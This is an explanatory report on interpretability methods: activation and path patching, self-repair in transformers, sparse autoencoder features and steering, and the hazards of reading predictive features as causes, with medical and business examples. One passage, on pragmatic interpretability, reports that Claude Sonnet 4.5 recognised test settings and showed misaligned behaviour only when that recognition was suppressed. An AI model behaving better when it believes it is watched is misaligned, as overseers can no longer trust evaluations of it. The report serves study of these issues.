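| Keep the component as it was, but give later components the values they would have after patching | Effect along the other paths through the component | Indirect effect |

A component can have a large total effect and no direct effect. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama 3.2 1B to answer exam questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student". Patching the early MLP layers changed the answers considerably. To measure direct effects, Poonia and Jain replaced a layer's contribution just before the final normalisation, so that the change could not affect other layers. Only MLP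 layers near the end of the network had an effect under this test, which means the early layers acted entirely through later ones.

### Path patching

Path patching changes what one component passes to another along a chosen route and leaves the first component's other connections unchanged. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalises the method by giving each route from input to output its own copy of the input.

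Take a network with two layers. The first doubles its input x, and the second squares the running sum it receives, which is x + 2x. With a separate copy of x for each route, the output is

(2x₃ + x₂)² + 2x₁ + x₀.

When every copy is 1, the output is 12. Setting one copy at a time to 0 shows how much depends on each route:

| Route | Output when its copy is 0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Input → output | 11 | 1 |
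| Input → layer 1 → output | 10 | 2 |
| Input → layer 2 → output | 7 | 5 |
| Input → layer 1 → layer 2 → output | 4 | 8 |

Layer 1 has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 8. Patching the whole layer lowers the output by 10, which is the layer's total effect. But the four drops add up to 16, more than the whole output, because layer 2 squares the sum of what arrives by its two incoming routes, which makes their effects interact.

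Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a popular explanation of how language models repeat earlier text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model is likely to predict "athan". According to the explanation, one head labels each word fragment with the fragment before it, and a later "induction head" finds the fragment labelled "N". In a small two-layer transformer, the researchers kept the original text on the routes named in the explanation and fed unrelated text into the other routes to the induction heads.

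The explanation scored 28 per cent on a scale where 0 per cent means no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter. Adding routes through first-layer heads that read the current fragment raised the score to 49 per cent. The expanded explanation described real routes but left out about half of what the induction heads did.

### Self-repair

Suppose a network's output is a + b, where b is a backup that takes over when a fails:

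b = 1 − a.

Normally a is 1, so b is 0 and the output is 1. Removing a, which researchers call ablation, means setting it to 0 here. The losses are then as follows:

| Effect of removing a | a | b | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: hold b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect: keep a, but let b act as if a were gone | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total: let b respond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who only removed a would conclude that it was useless, even though it produces the entire output of the intact network.

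A different mechanism can produce the same three losses. If b = −a, then b erases whatever a contributes, and the output is always 0. Removing a still has a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of −1 and a total effect of 0, but here a contributes nothing to the final output. Distinguishing a backup from an eraser requires the values in the intact network as well as the effects of removal.

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people, Mary and John, and end with "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", so they measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They identified three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent because other heads acted as backups.

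Wang and colleagues suspected that this resilience came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads.

Researchers removed each layer in turn while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. For most layers and prompts, the total damage was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost information they need. The rest of the network compensated most when a middle layer was removed, restoring about 70 per cent of the lost logit. This compensation combined backup, in which later attention layers contributed more, with reduced erasure, in which MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less.

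Normalisation can also repair the damage from removing a head. If the removal reduces the size of the running sum from 10 to 8, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows by a quarter. Rushing and Nanda demonstrated this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) by removing a head from the last layer of a small model, where no other component could respond.

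### How much does each kind of repair contribute?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these kinds of repair separately on the same name-completion task. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name and divided the result using the equation

H = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and H is the drop in the logit difference that remains at the output. R is the repair from "copy-suppression" heads. These heads normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when that name has less support. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. In the example with a and b, D and B are both 1, and H, R and N are 0.

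When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Backup supplied 0.51 of this and normalisation 0.14. The remaining 0.32, about a third of the total, came from reduced suppression by heads that worked against the correct answer in the intact network.

The equation divides up contributions to the output, but it doesn't show what would happen if a particular response were prevented. Gupta and colleagues tested this in six models from the Pythia family by holding selected heads at their normal values after the damage. The table shows the smallest and largest models, with all values in logits:

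| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Drop when all heads can respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Drop with backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Drop with backup and suppression heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, repair slightly more than offset the damage, and most of that repair disappeared when the selected heads were held fixed. In the largest model, most of the damage reached the output. The heads outside the removed and copy-suppression groups contributed a net 0.07 logits of repair, but holding the backup heads among them fixed increased the damage by 0.30 logits. The net contribution can be small even when the backup heads are important, because their response also affects later layers and because changes in other heads in the group make the damage worse.

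Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output from only the direct input to the backup heads. The backup heads then hardly responded, so they had been reacting to wider changes in the network. The evidence that larger models repair less comes mainly from sentences built from a fixed set of templates, so it may not hold for other tasks.

### Removing a component or restoring it

Researchers can patch a value from an altered prompt into a normal run to see whether the output breaks, or patch a normal value into a run on the altered prompt to see whether the output recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the results can differ. If the output requires both components A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either component is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but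 removing only one doesn't break it.

The cause and the mediator can interact here too, so the natural indirect effect of the prompt through a component can depend on whether the rest of the network is processing the normal or the altered prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this difference on the name-completion task, using three unrelated names in the altered prompts.

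For one name mover head in the small version of GPT-2, restoring its value raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. The interaction was therefore −2.281. Heads that help detect that "John" appears twice showed the opposite pattern. Removing them lowered the difference, but restoring them individually had little effect because the altered prompts contained no repeated name. All nine of these heads ranked among the top 26 for removal, but only one did for restoration.

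A head can matter less when removed than when restored without being a backup for a particular group. Wang and colleagues identified four backup heads that behave like name movers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of them had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, as expected of a backup.

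Interactions also affect whole groups of heads. Removing the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the mechanism for the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favoured the wrong name once the 26 were removed, although they had helped when the 26 were present.

### Finding circuits when components interact

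A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Testing every possible set would reveal all interactions, but even 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ subsets. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head a score and uses the scores to draw sets at random. It then patches all the heads in a set together and raises the scores of heads in sets with large effects. It begins with large sets, which can contain both a head and its backup, and gradually shrinks them to separate the members.

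The method can also hold some later components at their normal values. In the earlier example, holding b at 0 shows that removing a eliminates the entire output. Holding every later component fixed would measure only direct effects, so the method holds random subsets fixed and averages the results.

Averaging over sets of components held fixed reversed the ranking of the name movers and their backups. When the researchers patched each group without holding anything fixed, the backups had the larger effect, 0.74 against 0.14 for the name movers. With averaging, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

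The improvement on broader tests was modest. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in each of three models, using scores of at most 1 that favour small circuits:

| | JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | JuntaLearner, one setting per model | Patching one head at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the task when the circuit is patched | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Performance when everything else is patched | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
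| Damage to the task minus average damage to other tasks | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than testing heads individually. The tuned version did better, but the researchers chose its settings using these same scores, which favours the method. Holding later components fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and improved only the task-specific score in Qwen3. Starting with large sets helped in all three models. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage was speed in the largest model, Llama, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing heads one at a time.

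### Replacement values and prompts

Measuring any effect in this section involves comparing a component's normal value with a replacement, and the result depends on the replacement. Suppose a head adds 5 to the running sum on every prompt and a later layer always subtracts 5. The head provides no information about the prompt, yet replacing its value with zero changes the output by 5. Replacing it with its average across prompts leaves the output unchanged, because that average is also 5.

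Wang and colleagues therefore used averages instead of zeros. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages from the original sentences would still have contained the information that a name was repeated. McGrath and colleagues instead used values from 15 other prompts for each test, because the effect varied considerably between replacements.

Patching between prompts can find only components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing "The Colosseum" with "The Louvre" helps find the components that recall where a landmark is, while translating the prompt into Italian helps find those that represent its language. Neither comparison would detect a component that responds the same way to both prompts, even if the model's answer depended on it.

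The choice of prompt also affects how much the direction of patching matters. If a component M and the rest of the network B combine as M·B, the interaction between them is the change in M times the change in B. Halving both changes therefore reduces the interaction to a quarter. Very similar prompts make both changes small, so removing and restoring a component should give nearly the same result.

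Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues confirmed in the small version of GPT-2 that removal and restoration produce more similar rankings when the altered prompt is closer to the original. The rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the altered prompt only swapped the names "Mary" and "John". When it contained three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and 0.15 in the medium-sized version of GPT-2. But part of the mechanism can be missed when the prompts are similar. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads in the circuit ranked among the top 26, although one of them ranked second with unrelated names.

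Tests on artificial transformers with known mechanisms can miss this problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined 129 transformers that software had converted from small programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero, because the conversion stores each variable separately and each operation reads only the variables it needs.

A circuit may also be specific to one kind of question. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a two-step question with a one-step question. The two-step question requires knowing that the company Crytek made the game *Crysis 2* and that Crytek is associated with English, while the one-step question requires only the second fact. The two-step question involved additional components in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 Large. In a test of 100 two-step questions, some heads mainly affected the intermediate answer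 and others the final one, so a head's indirect effect also depends on which output the researchers measure.

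## Do internal features that track a concept also drive the output?

Before researchers can patch an internal feature, they have to decide which one to test. They usually start with features that track a concept they care about, such as whether a request is harmful, and they find these in three main ways:

- They train a probe to predict the concept from the activations and take the direction it learns.
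- They collect the texts on which a feature is most active and describe what those texts have in common. A second language model often writes the description.
- They run the model on texts with the concept and texts without it, then subtract one set's average activations from the other's.

All three methods detect association, so they can select a feature that later layers never use. The name given to a feature also depends on which texts are compared. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if the honest texts are also more formal, a feature that separates them from the dishonest ones could track either honesty or formality.

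### Reading a concept and writing it

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose one unit contains the concept plus noise and another contains only the noise, like the two channels in the heartbeat example. A probe would learn the weights (1, −1). But when the concept rises by one, the activations change by (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights to the activations is equivalent to raising the concept by two and lowering the noise by one.

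One form of steering changes the output by adding a direction v to the activations h. It replaces h with h + αv, where α is the strength.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has separate directions for detecting a feature and for adding it. Researchers train SAEs because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE has many more features than the layer has units, but only a few are active on any given input. It has two steps:

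z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activations h into feature activations z, most of which the function σ sets to zero. The decoder computes an approximation of h from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. To steer with feature i, researchers raise zᵢ and pass the decoder's output to the rest of the model.

This objective does not measure the model's output, so an SAE can learn a feature that helps reconstruct the activations even if later layers do not use it.

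### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words.

Both scores start from a list ℓ of 20 tokens (words or word fragments). The list comes from applying the model's final normalisation and output weights to the feature's decoder direction and keeping the tokens with the highest results. These are roughly the tokens the feature would promote if it acted on the output directly.

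The input score uses up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. Let T be the set of tokens on which the feature is most active, one from each sentence. The score is the share of them that also appear in ℓ:

S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|.

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature. They then find the token in ℓ that the model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and calculate

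P = (1 − r/|V|)·p,

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it.

Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between scored low on both.

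One early feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Moderate steering did not bring the concept into the text, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

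The "primary" feature affected the output through later layers that predict what follows "primary". A low output score therefore means only that a feature did not promote the tokens on its own list for one prompt, and the feature may still affect the output in other ways.

### How much does the output score improve steering?

Arad and colleagues steered the models on 50 short prompts and counted how often tokens from the list ℓ appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Keeping a random subset of the same size did not significantly raise the average. The comparison is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both use ℓ.

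The AxBench benchmark is a better test. A language model grades steered answers on whether they include the concept, are fluent and follow the instruction, and the combined score ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows results for two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
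| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the original AxBench result. Compared with the researchers' own unfiltered run, selection raised the score by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. Selection also removes the concepts whose features scored low, but the figures for LoRA and prompting come from the full benchmark, so the filtered SAE may have had an easier set of concepts.

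### What the weights show

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine a feature's input and output sides without running any text through the model. They compare its encoder direction with the vectors for input tokens to see which tokens would activate it, and its decoder direction with the output weights to see which tokens it would promote. They call a feature "semantic" if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and stand out clearly from the rest.

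On the output side, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 met this standard. The exact share depends on Liu and Deng's thresholds, but most features did not simply promote one group of related words. Some may instead influence where later layers attend. Liu and Deng found that features' involvement in the next layer's attention peaked in the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues had found low scores on both of their measures.

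Results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the input score may not work for every model. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a feature that detects "primary" can also have "primary" on its output list. Llama uses separate vectors, and in its early layers many features matched a group of input tokens but almost none matched a group of output tokens. Since the input score compares activating tokens with the output list, it would probably miss many of Llama's input features.

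Liu and Deng also removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. They compared the effect with that of removing a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit of the semantic feature's predicted token. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This confirms that the weights can predict an output effect, at least on the texts where a feature is most active. The experiment doesn't test the predictions about which tokens activate the feature.

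### Ten name features in GPT-2

A feature that responds very selectively to a concept doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small while the model completed sentences about two people, such as the earlier Mary and John example. Ten features were each much more active when a particular name was the correct answer than when it was the repeated name. For each feature, the table shows the ratio between these two average activations and how many logits the correct name's lead over the other name fell by when Munigety removed the feature.

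| Name | Selectivity ratio | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.56, but ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, and the correlation shrinks to −0.24 without Sid and Eve. The measurements also vary between tests. Removing Sid's feature caused a drop of 0.34 in this experiment and 0.85 in another with the same kind of sentence.

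The ratio exaggerates small differences. If a feature's activation is 30 for the correct name, reducing its activation in the other case from 2 to 0.1 raises the ratio from 15 to 300. This small change doesn't imply a larger effect on the output. The data therefore give a reason not to rank features by selectivity, but they don't show that selective features are usually weaker causes.

Munigety also reworded the sentences, for example by replacing "John gave" with "it was John who handed". The features remained strongly active, but removing one now caused an average drop of 0.42, compared with 0.89 before. A feature can therefore still detect a concept well even when its effect on the output changes.

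Removing the 15 most selective features together left the model correct on 98 per cent of prompts. Self-repair could explain part of this, but each feature also mainly concerns one name, so removing all 15 may take away only one or two that matter for a given prompt.

### Features matched to a known truth

Nobody has a complete list of the correct features in a real model, so *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a toy network trained to compress 32 known quantities into eight units and then reconstruct them. The network learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained two SAEs on its activations, one good and one deliberately poor, and matched each quantity to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction.

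A quantity counted as recovered if the cosine similarity of its match was at least 0.90, ignoring sign. The good SAE recovered all 22 quantities and the poor one recovered 18. But two of the matched features in the good SAE and three in the poor one were never active when their quantity was present alone.

The cause was the same in all five cases. To save space, the network stored pairs of quantities in opposite directions. In a simplified version with one unit, its activation is

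h = A − B,

and the SAE has a feature with activation max(0, h). When only A is present, h is positive and the feature is active. When only B is present, h is negative and the feature is zero. Because the matching rule ignored signs, it assigned the same feature to both quantities.

Removing the feature when B is present does nothing, because its activation is already zero. But forcing the activation to a negative value raises B in the network's output. In Bal's tests, the intended quantity changed 143 to 310 times as much as the other quantities did on average. The direction can therefore be used for steering even though the feature is useless for detecting B. However, the SAE never produces a negative activation in normal operation, so the feature doesn't ordinarily have this effect.

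Requiring the signs to agree would have rejected all five matches. The paper's abstract gives a much higher failure rate of up to 77 per cent, but this figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the poor SAE's 22 nearest matches failed. Only one of those 17 had reached the similarity threshold.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched features was never active on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate for real models.

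### Concepts, functions and changing effects

A feature can affect the output in every prompt, but not always in the same direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of feature in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Value-like features relate to a concept, such as the country a city is in, while pointer-like features relate to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

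Hoang and colleagues chose the value-like features with a method that looks for features that can change the model's answer about which country a city is in. They chose the pointer-like features by activity alone, keeping those active in at least 90 per cent of a task's examples. They then removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. The table combines the results from three types of SAE and leaves out features with too few usable contexts.

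| Pattern of the effects | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few directions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Spread over many directions | 2,589 | 74 |
| Other patterns | 26 | 0 |
| No pattern the method could classify | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

About 19 per cent of the value-like features had effects confined to a few directions, compared with 1 per cent of the pointer-like ones. Few features in either group had effects in a single consistent direction. The comparison is incomplete because the method left more than half of the features in each group unclassified.

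Pointer-like features can still be essential to a task. In one task, the model had to find certain words in a list and give the label the prompt had assigned to them. On questions the model had answered correctly, removing nine features from one SAE reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent. Removing nine random features with similar activity left accuracy at 94 per cent on average.

The two results are compatible because a feature's effect can depend on the context. A feature that helps with copying should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Arad and colleagues' output score would probably miss such a feature because it uses a single neutral prompt and a fixed list of tokens.

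### Can features chosen by activity steer well?

Despite these problems, a feature's activity can be a useful guide to its effects on the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to users' tags for posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. A feature is a good match for the tag "baseball" if it is active on many of the tokens in posts about baseball and on few in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that met a minimum output score and tested them on AxBench with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

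On several of the sites' topics, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but worse than prompting. Simple baselines scored much lower. For example, adding the difference between two average activations had scored 0.32 and 0.16 in the two layers that AxBench tested.

The comparison favours the SAE in some respects. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all. Their concepts were also simple, popular topics, and prompting did better on them too. But the gap between steering and prompting in how well the answers included the concept mostly closed, so easier topics do not fully explain steering's improvement.

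Leaving out the output score made steering only modestly worse, so the features chosen by activity alone already had much of the intended effect. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activity is of little use for choosing features to steer with. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that the two studies measure activity differently. A feature that is active throughout a post about baseball may represent the topic, while one that is active only on the word "primary" may just detect that word.

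### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should match their claims to the kind of evidence they have. The table gives examples based on their paper.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes refusal |
| A description predicts when a feature is active | The feature distinguishes these texts from others | The feature plays the role that the description names |
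| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism of refusal, and it will work on new prompts |

Many directions can have the same effect on the output, so successful steering doesn't identify a unique mechanism. Suppose the logit of "No" is 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are activations. Adding (1, 0) to them raises the logit by 2, as does adding (0, 2) or (0.5, 1). An experimenter who tried only one of these would see it work, but could not conclude that the model normally uses that direction to refuse.

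Joshi and colleagues place claims about what a change would have done on a particular prompt at a higher level than claims about average effects. Researchers can often test a claim about a particular prompt in a neural network by making the change and running the same prompt again, but the result applies only to that prompt and that change.

Joshi and colleagues had language models label 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often published claims go further than the evidence. In 53.5 per cent, the wording could be read as a stronger claim than the method supported. They counted words such as "encodes" and "represents" as the strongest kind of causal claim, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information. The share fell to 47 per cent when they excluded gaps that depended solely on such conventions.

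### Is it enough that a feature is useful?

Some researchers reply that interpretability can be worthwhile without identifying a unique mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recommends judging methods by their success on proxy tasks, whose measurable results should indicate progress towards a larger goal, such as making AI safe.

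The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, judging them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had expected probes based on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

Their main example of a useful intervention comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They could tell from this that the zero was unreliable, without a full account of how the model recognises a test.

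Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that this depends on why the method worked. In the Sonnet example, the steered model's behaviour is enough to cast doubt on the original test. But treating 8 per cent as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside tests also assumes that the intervention removed the model's recognition of the test without itself making misbehaviour more or less likely.

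## What goes wrong when selected features are read as causes?

People often read a selected feature as a cause because they need to decide something, such as whom to admit to hospital or where to spend an advertising budget. Even if the predictor is accurate, the decision can be wrong because the decision itself may change something that stayed the same throughout the data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

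In the 1990s, a research project in the United States tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on 14,199 hospital patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. The models used 46 features, including age, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma, to predict which patients would die.

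*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a method that learned simple if-then rules found, in one of the project's datasets, that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. In their view, people with asthma probably noticed breathing problems sooner, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes to intensive care. This explanation relied on the doctors' judgement because the 46 features did not include treatment.

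If they were right, asthma affected survival along two paths. It made pneumonia more dangerous, but it also led to better care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 10 per cent of patients without asthma under ordinary care. It kills 20 per cent of patients with asthma under the same care, but only 5 per cent of them in intensive care. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, and the others get ordinary care, asthma's total effect is to lower the death rate by 5 percentage points. Its controlled direct effect, with everyone under ordinary care, is to raise the death rate by 10 points.

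The rule describes the total effect under existing practice, but a doctor choosing the level of care needs to know the risk at each level. Someone who read the rule as a sign that asthma was harmless might send these patients home, which would remove the treatment that had kept them alive. Recording treatment as a feature would not help in this example, because no patient with asthma received ordinary care, so a model could not learn the figure of 20 per cent from the data.

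Selection could also explain the association between asthma and survival, because the data cover only patients admitted to hospital. If doctors admitted patients with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but admitted others only when it was severe, asthma would predict survival among inpatients regardless of the treatment's effect. Admission would then be a collider, like getting tested in the early COVID-19 studies.

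The models predicted well. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that one set of rules classified 35 per cent of 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 99 per cent of these survived. But they survived in hospital, and both papers from the 1990s state that using such predictions to send people home requires assuming that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals could not show that asthma violated this assumption, because those patients received the same care. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future deaths could use the asthma pattern as it stands.

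The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too, and nobody could see what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which gives each feature a visible weight. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

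Caruana and colleagues later analysed the data with a more accurate model that still shows each feature's contribution separately. They found the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also predicted lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. Patients with no recorded blood urea measurement had a lower predicted risk as well, which suggests that doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy, and skipping the test would not itself lower anyone's risk.

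Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data does not solve the problem, because a model could still partly infer it from features such as wheezing. He recommends training the model with asthma included and then editing its contribution, but the correct value has to come from outside the data. In the invented example, setting the contribution to zero would give patients with asthma a predicted risk of about 10 per cent, half their actual risk under ordinary care.

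### Bug reports and subscription renewals

Nobody knows the true effect of asthma in the pneumonia data. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a company, so every effect was known. They then trained a model built from small decision trees to predict who would renew a subscription.

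The causal graph contains these arrows:

- Need for the product → renewal, usage, discount, bugs reported
- Usage → renewal, bugs encountered, advertising
- Time since last upgrade → renewal, advertising
- Bugs encountered → renewal, bugs reported
- Sales calls → renewal, need for the product, interactions with the company
- Interactions, discount, state of the economy → renewal

The dataset leaves out the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs encountered. The table compares what SHAP showed about the model with the true effects.

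| Feature | Relation to predicted renewal | True effect on renewal | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | – |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive | Interactions receive part of the credit |
| Advertising | Positive | None | Usage and last upgrade affect both |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Need, which is hidden, affects both |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Need, which is hidden, affects both |

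The three features with the highest importance were discount, advertising and bugs reported. Two have no effect on renewal, and the model's relation between the third and renewal has the wrong sign. The score for the economy is right because the economy is independent of all the other influences on renewal.

Customers who need the product use it more, encounter more bugs and are more likely to report them. They also tend to renew. Reporting a bug is therefore a sign of need, much as yellow fingers were a sign of smoking. A manager who thought bug reports caused renewals and added bugs to the product would lose customers. In the simulation's equations, one extra bug lowers a 50 per cent chance of renewal to 49.6 per cent, while one extra unit of need raises it to 78 per cent.

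Advertising is a more dangerous case because the result looks plausible. The company spends more on customers who use the product often or have recently had an upgrade, and both groups renew more. Advertising spend combines usage and upgrades, the two causes, in one number, so a model that favours simplicity may use it instead of them.

Dillon and colleagues correct this error with double machine learning, which has three steps:

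1. Predict advertising from the other features, and subtract the prediction from the actual spending.
2. Predict renewal from the same features, and subtract that prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Measure how the remainder of renewal changes with the remainder of advertising.

Shah and Peters' independence test also compares the errors of two predictions. Here the method correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). It worked because the dataset includes both common causes, usage and the last upgrade, and because advertising also varies a little at random. If the common causes determined advertising exactly, the first step would leave no variation in advertising to analyse.

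For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested, and the dataset does not record interest. A simplified linear system shows why the method fails. Let N be the customer's need, and let

Discount = −N + e₁
Renewal = 0.2·Discount + N + e₂,

where N and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The true effect is 0.2, but without N the estimate is −0.3, however many customers the company has. Suppose the dataset also contains usage, a noisy measure of need equal to N + e₃. Controlling for it moves the estimate only to −0.13, which still has the wrong sign.

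Each sales call adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal directly, 0.105 through interactions and about 0.13 through need. Because interactions are a mediator, controlling for them in double machine learning would leave their part of the effect out of the estimate, as in the Table 2 fallacy. A model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the total effect, since nothing in the simulation influences who receives a call.

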